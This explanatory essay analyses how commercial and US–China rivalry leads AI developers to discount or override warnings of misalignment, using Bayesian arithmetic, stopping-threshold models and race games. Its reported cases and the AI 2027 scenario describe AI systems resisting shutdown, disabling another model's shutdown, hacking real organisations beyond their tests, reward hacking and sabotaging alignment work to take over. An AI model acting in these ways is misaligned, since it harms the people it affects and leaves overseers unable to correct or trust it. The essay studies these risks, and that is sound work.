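# How competition between AI developers, and between the United States and China, leads warnings of misalignment to be discounted

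## What it means to discount a warning of misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. It differs from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, distinguish the two by where the harm starts, because misalignment can do damage even when every human involved meant well. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that strong enough safeguards might still keep a misaligned system under control. Researchers most fear a capable system that has the wrong aims and also resists correction.

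The words "or uses means" extend the definition of misalignment to how an AI pursues an aim, as well as the aim itself. After OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported two experts' opinions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had "not gone rogue", since it did what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it, and under this definition he is right.

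To discount a warning of misalignment is to give it less weight than the evidence supports. A warning is an observation that raises the probability of dangerous misalignment without settling the question. Developers seldom get proof of misalignment, so someone has to decide how much weight each warning deserves, and that person usually works for a company and in a country that both have rivals.

### One act, several explanations

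*Why did my model do that*, by Aditya and Gerson, starts with a hypothetical coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its developers catch it inserting a bug into the program that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but it could also be confusion or an ordinary mistake, and a confused system needs a very different fix from a scheming one.

If the agent has an aim of its own that persists from task to task, removing the bug achieves little, because the agent will try something else. This explanation is the most worrying and the hardest to confirm.

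A model can also learn a shortcut in training. Developers improve models by rewarding success on practice tasks, and if a task has a loophole, the model earns the reward for exploiting it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Misbehavior that comes from reward hacking can still be serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 practice environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its enclosure, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before that training, the model did nothing as severe.

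Sometimes a flawed test produces the warning. Palisade Research, a safety group, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, the model received notice that its next request would shut the machine down. It made that request straight away in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84%. When they added that this instruction outranked all others, it reached 100% and stayed there even when they told the model that they would wipe it and install a successor. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though they did not rule the drive out.

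The cause may also be a security fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An incident can have more than one cause. The open connection explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why one version kept attacking after recognising that its target was real.

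### Four responses to a warning

Imagine a company called Halden, three weeks from releasing an agent that looks after customers' servers.

Halden holds two million records of the agent at work, but its managers put off searching them until after the release. This is a failure to look at the evidence rather than a misreading of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. Evidence can also go unread for more ordinary reasons. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 dated from April, and the company began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

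Now suppose a Halden engineer searches and finds eleven records in which the agent switched off the log of its own actions. She discounts the warning if she decides, without testing anything, that the agent was saving disk space, and closes the file. Anthropic has reported something similar among its own staff. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

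In another version, the engineer takes the records seriously and writes a worried memo, but her manager's summary for the executive who approves releases mentions "minor logging issues". Halden's staff understand the warning but fail to pass it on. The executive may reason well from the summary and still approve a release she would have stopped had she seen the memo.

In the final case, the executive gets the full memo and puts the chance of something dangerous at one in six. She releases the agent anyway, because a rival will launch a similar one next month and she thinks customers are safer with hers. She is overriding the warning, which means accepting what it implies and continuing for other reasons. One anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand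 that outsized harms are probable". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, predicts that a limited disaster could raise competitors' estimates of the danger and still barely slow them.

All four cases look the same from outside because the developer releases the agent in each, but they need different remedies. More searching doesn't help when an executive already knows about the problem. Overriding a warning may be a good or a bad decision, whereas discounting one is a mistake about the facts, whatever anyone then decides.

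### How much weight a warning deserves

"Less weight than the evidence supports" needs a measure. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of dangerous misalignment before the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. If the prior probability is 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19. Observing a behaviour that is four times as likely in a dangerous system as in one that is not raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%.

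Of 1,000 such systems, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. If 40% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones switch off their logs, 20 dangerous systems and 95 harmless ones do so. Dangerous systems are then 20 of the 115 that switch off their logs, which is again 17%.

If the evidence supports a ratio of four and Halden's engineer treats it as one and a half, she ends up at about 7%. One slip of that size may change no decision, but slips add up. Two independent warnings with a ratio of four take the probability from 5% to 46%. Shaved to one and a half each, they take it to 11%. (They do have to be independent. Running the same faulty test twice adds next to nothing.)

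Nobody has counted the dangerous AI systems, so these inputs are judgements, and honest people will disagree about them. The arithmetic is still useful because it turns a vague reassurance into a definite claim that other people can check. Anyone who answers a warning with "the test was badly built" is claiming that a harmless system would have behaved that way about as often as a dangerous one, which would make the ratio close to one.

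It also shows why outcomes are poor evidence of good judgement. At 17%, the system is harmless about five times in six, so an engineer who dismisses the warning will usually see nothing bad happen, but only through luck. An engineer who weighed the warning correctly was not biased, even if harm followed.

### When a charitable reading is justified

A charitable reading attributes a warning to a harmless or easily repaired cause, and it is often correct. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Devoted ape researchers mistook signs they had unwittingly prompted for real sentences, and some AI evidence has the same weakness. In a much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website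 TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told or trained models to underperform, so the models' underperformance could be explained by obedience.

Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, without denying that AI systems might scheme. They add that safety researchers are sincerely worried but prone to read too much into the evidence. Overestimating how strongly evidence points to misalignment is the same kind of error as underestimating it.

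Reasonable doubt differs from discounting in what the doubter did at the time. A reasonable doubter names the harmless explanation, works out what would count against it, and checks where practical. She also holds good news to the same standard. If Halden's engineer would accept a clean test run without asking how well the test was built, she cannot dismiss a bad run on the ground that the test may have been built badly.

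The DeepMind researchers met this standard. If unclear instructions caused the resistance, clear ones should end it, and they did. A commenter on their post objected that a model might still recognize that shutdown would obstruct its goals, but rank explicit instructions higher. That is a fair objection to calling the model safe, but it is a weaker one to the researchers' narrower conclusion that this particular test gave little evidence about self-preservation either way. An explanation that fits one test also may not fit another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song's team left out any wording that stressed the importance of the task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism.

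The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models are a harder case. In July the company judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model in a test. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was offline, and Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. If that explained the attacks, clearer signs of a real target should have stopped them. In September Anthropic reported testing this on a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The researchers edited the evidence and restarted the model partway through the run. It mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now called the conduct misaligned, describing it as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased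 towards carrying on. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so the July explanation remained more plausible for that model.

The UK AI Security Institute responded similarly to a separate incident. In August 2026, in a passage quoted by the software writer Simon Willison, it said it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that by October the institute's researchers had edited the model's working notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

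Anthropic's July reading was wrong, but that alone does not show that the company discounted a warning. It published within a week of finding the incidents, gave its reasons, kept testing and publicly reversed itself. However, it had treated Claude's written reasoning as a reliable report of what Claude believed, and it later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It also included the charitable reading in a list of ways its case differed from OpenAI's, and a competitor has an obvious interest in the milder reading of its own case. The fairest description seems to be overconfidence on thin evidence, later corrected. The public record is not enough to establish whether rivalry played any part.

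Demanding proof does not remove the need to weigh weaker evidence. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and graded the overall case "weakly plausible", a description of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous behaviour ever will, because responsible researchers cannot stage that behaviour for real. Anyone who refuses to act until such a study arrives is treating all the evidence before it as uninformative (a likelihood ratio of one), perhaps permanently. Reassuring results may not carry over to real use either, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

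### Who competes, and for what

Most of the people who weigh these warnings work at frontier developers, the companies training AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI compete for customers, researchers and capital. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Martin likened their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. A company that acts on a warning may lose months of work and, as a result, its place in the market.

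American developers also compete with Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the two governments have a stake in this competition. Each side fears losing military and economic advantage as well as sales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that both companies and states may value safety and still believe that going slower would leave them at a strategic disadvantage. It adds that competition does not always make systems less safe, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can encourage safety.

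## How a rival changes the case for stopping without changing the evidence

Halden's executive released her agent partly because a competitor was about to launch a similar one. The competitor's launch date is no evidence about her own agent, which would have switched off its logs anyway. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same probability of danger, about 17%, with or without a competitor. But a competitor can change how high that probability must be before stopping becomes the better choice. A small decision model separates this threshold from the probability of danger and shows when someone can fully accept a warning and still be right to continue.

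### A threshold for stopping

Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerously misaligned, and L the loss if Halden leaves a dangerously misaligned agent in place. The expected loss from continuing is pL. Pausing has an ordinary cost, C, which covers idle staff, late revenue and customers who go without a useful product. If Halden has no rival and a pause removes the danger, it should pause when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the stopping threshold.

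A rival brings in two more quantities. G is the added loss if the rival takes the lead while Halden waits. The other, r, is the chance that the rival causes the same loss anyway when Halden's agent is dangerous, perhaps because both companies trained their agents in the same way and produced the same fault. Pausing still leaves an expected loss of prL, so it prevents only p(1 − r)L. It is the better choice when

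p(1 − r)L > C + G

which makes the stopping threshold

(C + G) / ((1 − r)L)

Suppose L is 100 and C is 2. (The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter.)

| Situation | G | r | Stopping threshold | Better choice at p = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 0 | 2% | Pause |
| A rival may take the lead | 3 | 0 | 5% | Pause |
| The rival has an even chance of causing the same loss | 3 | 0.5 | 10% | Pause |
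| The rival will very probably cause the same loss | 3 | 0.9 | 50% | Continue |

The threshold rises from 2% to 50%, although the agent and the evidence about it stay the same. At 17%, continuing is the better choice only in the last row.

G increases the loss from pausing, while r reduces the benefit. A small change in r matters more the closer r is to 1. Increasing r from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 10% to 12.5%, but increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the threshold from 50% to 100%, at which point even certainty that the agent is dangerous gives no reason to pause.

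When r reaches 1, the size of the loss no longer matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a similar result for two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that could do all human cognitive work. A catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it, so the loss cancels when each compares deploying with waiting, and making the catastrophe worse gives neither more reason to wait. But the loss cancels only if waiting also leaves the probability of catastrophe more or less unchanged. If two people are in a boat and both will drown if either drills a hole, each still has an excellent reason not to drill unless the other is going to do it anyway.

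The 2% starting point depends on the values chosen for L and C, and a larger loss would make it much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner with no rival who must choose between having transformative AI and doing without it, when misalignment would mean immediate extinction. Under one set of assumptions, the planner would accept at most about a 0.0028% probability of misalignment. In the terms used here, L is then about 36,000 times C.

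For governments, the larger uncertainty may be G. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in almost every field) or pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and calculates how bad the catastrophe would have to be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state should pause even while its rival races. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the harm would have to be about nine times the benefit if the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. That threshold falls to about six times if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, or to about two times if the race stays winner-takes-all but the states are less certain about the technology. So even in a model built around rivalry, pausing alone is sometimes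 in a state's own interest, and it becomes easier to justify as the winner's advantage shrinks.

### What an investigation is worth

Halden could also investigate before deciding. The most it should spend on an investigation is the value of perfect information, which is what a test would be worth if it showed for certain whether the agent is dangerous. That value comes entirely from the chance that the result changes what Halden does.

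Suppose G = 3, r = 0.5 and the chance that the agent is harmful is 17% (4 in 23). Halden would then pause without a test, so the benefit of the test is that it might spare the company a needless pause. The chance that the agent is harmless is 19 in 23, and a needless pause loses Halden 5 units, so the test is worth about 4.1 units.

At r = 0.9, Halden would continue if there were no test, so the test helps only when it catches a dangerous agent, which happens 4 times in 23. Pausing then prevents an expected loss of 10 units but gives up 5, a net gain of 5, so the test is worth only about 0.9 units on average.

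Rivalry reduces the value of investigating only through r, the believed probability that the harm will happen anyway. Fear of losing the lead has the opposite effect, because it increases the loss from a needless pause. With no rival, that loss would be only 2 units, so the test would be worth about 1.7.

Real tests make mistakes, which strengthens the effect. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous agents and 20% of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability of danger from 17% to 46%, and a clean result lowers it to 5%. At r = 0.5, where the threshold is 10%, Halden would pause after a flag and continue after a clean result, and the test is worth about 1.7 units. At r = 0.9, even a flag leaves the probability below the 50% threshold. Halden would release the agent whatever the test found, so the test is worth nothing.

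A manager who is convinced that a rival will do the same harm may therefore see no point in searching two million records, and by this arithmetic she would be right. She has not misjudged any evidence, because she has none, but she will also never find out whether the danger was 80% all along. The arithmetic also leaves out other uses for a result. Halden might find the fault and repair it without a long pause, or warn the rival about it, which would lower r.

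Investigating also takes time. In ordinary investment theory, uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible decision, because the investor may learn something by waiting. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a race makes waiting less valuable because the player who waits may come second, and waiting gives no protection if the other player's system causes a catastrophe.

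### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a pause removes all the danger from Halden's own agent. If nobody finds the fault during the pause, or the repair only hides it, some of the danger will remain. A pause that averts half the danger has half the benefit, so every threshold doubles. At r = 0.5, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%, so a 17% chance of danger now favours continuing.

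Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a country that leads a rival by six months and then pauses alone for a year while carrying on with safety research. When both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%, and the leader's own systems account for 67 of those 80 points. The pause cuts the leader's contribution to 19 points, so it averts roughly 70% of the leader's own danger. A pause that effective would put Halden's threshold at about 14% instead of 10%. (Gan's probabilities belong to an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.)

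The effect of slowing down also depends on timing. Gan also tried a rule that slowed the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling. The rule lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the rival was left out of the calculation, but raised it from 80% to 97% when the rival was racing. The delay came late in the race, when systems were most dangerous, and gave the rival time to catch up with equally dangerous systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points in its baseline case, while one that begins after about month 13 does not lower it. Halden's formula has no term for extra danger that a pause creates elsewhere, so anyone who expects such an effect has to add it to G.

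That makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Suppose the executive sets r at 0.9 because the rival's agent probably has the same fault, and then adds to G the harm the rival's agent will do to customers. She has counted that harm once to reduce the benefit of pausing and again to increase its downside.

There is a less obvious version of this mistake when L is a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A rival that destroys everyone, itself included, has not gained a lead worth having, so G should count only where the rival avoids the catastrophe. With that correction, the threshold is

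(C + G) / ((1 − r)L + rG)

and at r = 0.9 it falls from 50% to about 39%. The correction is small here because G is small. It grows when people think that losing the race would be nearly as bad as losing control of the AI.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers and strangers would suffer nine-tenths of L, and Halden counts only its own tenth, its threshold is 50% even when r is zero. A company that counts everybody's losses but is nearly sure its rival will cause them anyway has the same threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two companies apart, because both could say that competition left them no choice, but only the second would have a reason that the people at risk might accept.

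### The guesses about the rival

Overriding a warning can therefore be rational, and even responsible. An executive who accepts the 17%, counts the losses of everyone affected and has good grounds for putting r at 0.9 should continue, and she can do so without discounting the warning.

Her decision is only as sound as those grounds, though. With G at 3, continuing is the better choice at 17% only if r is above about 0.71. With r at 0.5, it is better only if G is above about 6.7. An executive who wants to release the agent can justify it by nudging either number up while leaving her engineers' estimate of the danger unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only how she read the warning would find nothing wrong.

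She also has less evidence for estimating r and G than for estimating p. Halden can run more tests on its own agent, but it has no access to the rival's and may know little about the rival's plans. One assumption about the rival can greatly change the result of even a careful model. In the 12-month pause that Gan modelled, the overall probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish then ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending against its systems. If the rival's development runs to completion, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. No test of the leader's own AI could show which of these cases applies.

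Roussel and colleagues note that states act on their beliefs about these quantities, not on the true values. Companies do too. A partial check on an executive's estimate of r is to ask whether it would have been the same the week before the warning. If it was 0.5 then and is 0.9 now, and nothing has happened at the rival, the warning has probably changed the estimate even though it had no bearing on r.

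### A fictional committee's decision

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people facing this choice with far more at stake. The scenario is fiction, but it was meant as a serious forecast. In it, the American company OpenBrain leads the world in AI, and by September 2027 its research depends on a system called Agent-4. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind.

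Two signs worry OpenBrain's safety team. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which would make sense if the system had been secretly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. Both signs could have innocent explanations, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The team writes a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

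The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project relies on a system that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance it will take over. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The United States could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4, so work can continue at almost full speed.

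"Inconclusive" is a statement about p, and it favours continuing only if p is below the threshold. Nobody on either side gives a number for p or for the threshold. The Chinese lead is a statement about G. If losing control of AI counts as 100 and a Chinese victory as 10, with C still at 2, the threshold is 12% when r is zero. If a Chinese victory counts as 50, the threshold is 52%. Two members who read the memo the same way could therefore vote differently because one fears a Chinese victory more.

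Nobody at the meeting mentions r, the chance that DeepCent's AI would cause the same disaster, which would count both for and against pausing. With a Chinese victory at 50 and r at 0.5, the simple formula gives a threshold above 100%, which means never pausing. The corrected formula gives 69%, because it doesn't count a Chinese victory in cases where China loses control of its own AI.

The scenario splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders are too easily persuaded that the problem is gone. What may have begun as overriding has become discounting. Agent-4 is in fact misaligned, and it designs a successor that is loyal to itself. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' case for misalignment, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. That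 offer should have lowered both G and r, but OpenBrain's leadership asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. The American and Chinese AIs later strike a deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies in isolation. The copies contradict each other. The team works out that Agent-4 has been hiding its research so that it can align the next system to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down. As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead by December 2027. It recovers the lead only because the government has by then transferred most of the computing power of its American competitors to it. DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned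 as well, but OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that stays under human control, though for a time only a small committee controls it.

The two endings cannot settle whether continuing was reasonable, because AI 2027 stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned. It endorses neither ending as a plan and calls the second one's technical assumptions optimistic, though it considers slowing down the better choice. The second ending is more useful for showing how a warning can be investigated without either shutting Agent-4 down for good or carrying on as before. The committee first takes limited steps, and these produce the evidence that settles the matter.

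Those steps worked partly because Agent-4 let them happen. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, is built on the possibility that a system so capable and so misaligned would not "go down without a fight". It also puts OpenBrain's two strongest American competitors only a month behind, which raises G. An agent that resists makes a pause less likely to avert the harm, and that would raise the threshold even if OpenBrain had no rivals.

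## What race models and a behavioural experiment show

Halden's executive treated her rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival's executive is making the same calculation about Halden. If each expects the other to cut corners, both companies may take risks that neither would take alone. Researchers use race models to work out how large this effect can be.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the best-known race models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has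 a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, when an equally careful rival would otherwise have won, is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

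s = µ/(en)

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A higher µ makes the race safer because capability then counts for more, and skimping on safety gains a team less.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely in the model when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ still at 2, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability in equilibrium. A winner with a capability of 1.2 therefore chooses 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Now suppose the other team's capability is 1.0 and both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.2, because the weaker team could score 1.0 by dropping every precaution.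 The chance of disaster doubles to 80%.

Knowing the rival's position helps when the gap is wide. A team with a capability of 1.8 that knows its rival has only 0.6 can take every precaution and still win. If it didn't know, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and leave a 10% chance of disaster. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

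| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own can make the race more dangerous or safer than knowing only one's own, depending on the enmity and on µ. In the last row, it makes the race safer.

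Every team in this model judges the danger correctly. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.2 knows that it is accepting an 80% chance of disaster if it wins, which makes its choice a pure case of overriding. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety as a possible refinement but leave it out, so their teams never receive a warning that they could discount.

### Models with luck, more firms and time to react

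The highest score always wins in the Armstrong model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. Cutting corners gains less when luck matters more, so the risk usually falls as m falls. The result about information changes as well. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own when m is above 6, but safer when m is below 6.

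One of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Still, the missile race is a good example of a country taking extra risk because it was wrong about its rival, which could have happened even if it had judged the dangers of its own programme perfectly.

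*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects risk, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In an article published by her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well compete for the prize.

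The same reasoning raised Halden's stopping threshold, but in that case r, the chance that the rival causes the same harm anyway, was a fixed number. According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach should cause its competitors to slow down too. If so, a firm that estimates r from how its rivals behave while it races will set r too high and may override a warning it should have acted on.

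Companies can also react to each other over time, which the one-off choice in the Armstrong model rules out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms care only about profit, so fear of losing their own future earnings can be enough to restrain them.

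In this model, unlike Armstrong's, secrecy makes the race more dangerous. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a system can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm is too slow to detect that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better information about rivals can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether firms can use it to respond to each other's restraint.

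In both models, the firms know how dangerous the technology is. If the risk were high enough for pacing to be the only equilibrium, but both firms had discounted the warnings and believed it was low, they would race, and each would correctly expect the other to race. A modest misreading of the evidence could remove all restraint if it moved both firms' estimates of the risk below that level.

### An experiment with 338 people

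All these models assume that players work out their best choice, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them in a simple race, asking each to represent a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

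At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. The loser got no prize but kept the points from each round and faced no setback.

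When the maximum chance of a setback was 60%, two players could expect 59 points each if both always chose Safe, but only 27 each if both always chose Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Safe throughout a nine-round race, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, with less than a 7% chance of a setback, and would earn about 103 points on average. Even a player who understood the risk perfectly therefore had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe.

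Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both conditions.

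The researchers added the 10% condition later, and the figure in that condition was 64%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The three conditions also ran at different times and had different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to the size of a risk.

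The more interesting findings come from exploratory analysis, which researchers choose after seeing some of the data and which is more likely to turn up patterns that are due to chance. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In the two fullest regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent had a coefficient of 0.64 or 0.61. These are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so they mean that the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 or 1.8 times as high. Someone who would play Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the opponent would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. (Strictly, this applies to players in an average race position whose own last move was Safe.)

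The effect was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play throughout. In that regression, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the stronger association may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than one player's reaction to the other's latest move.

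The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead multiplied a player's odds of playing Unsafe by 0.74 (p = 0.048) in the regression that included the player's first-round choice, and by 0.79 (p = 0.11) in the regression without it. Only the first result was significant, and only barely. After a player's own Unsafe move, a lead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Roussel and colleagues also expect a state that has fallen behind to be tempted to cut corners, which is plausible, but this experiment gives it only limited support.

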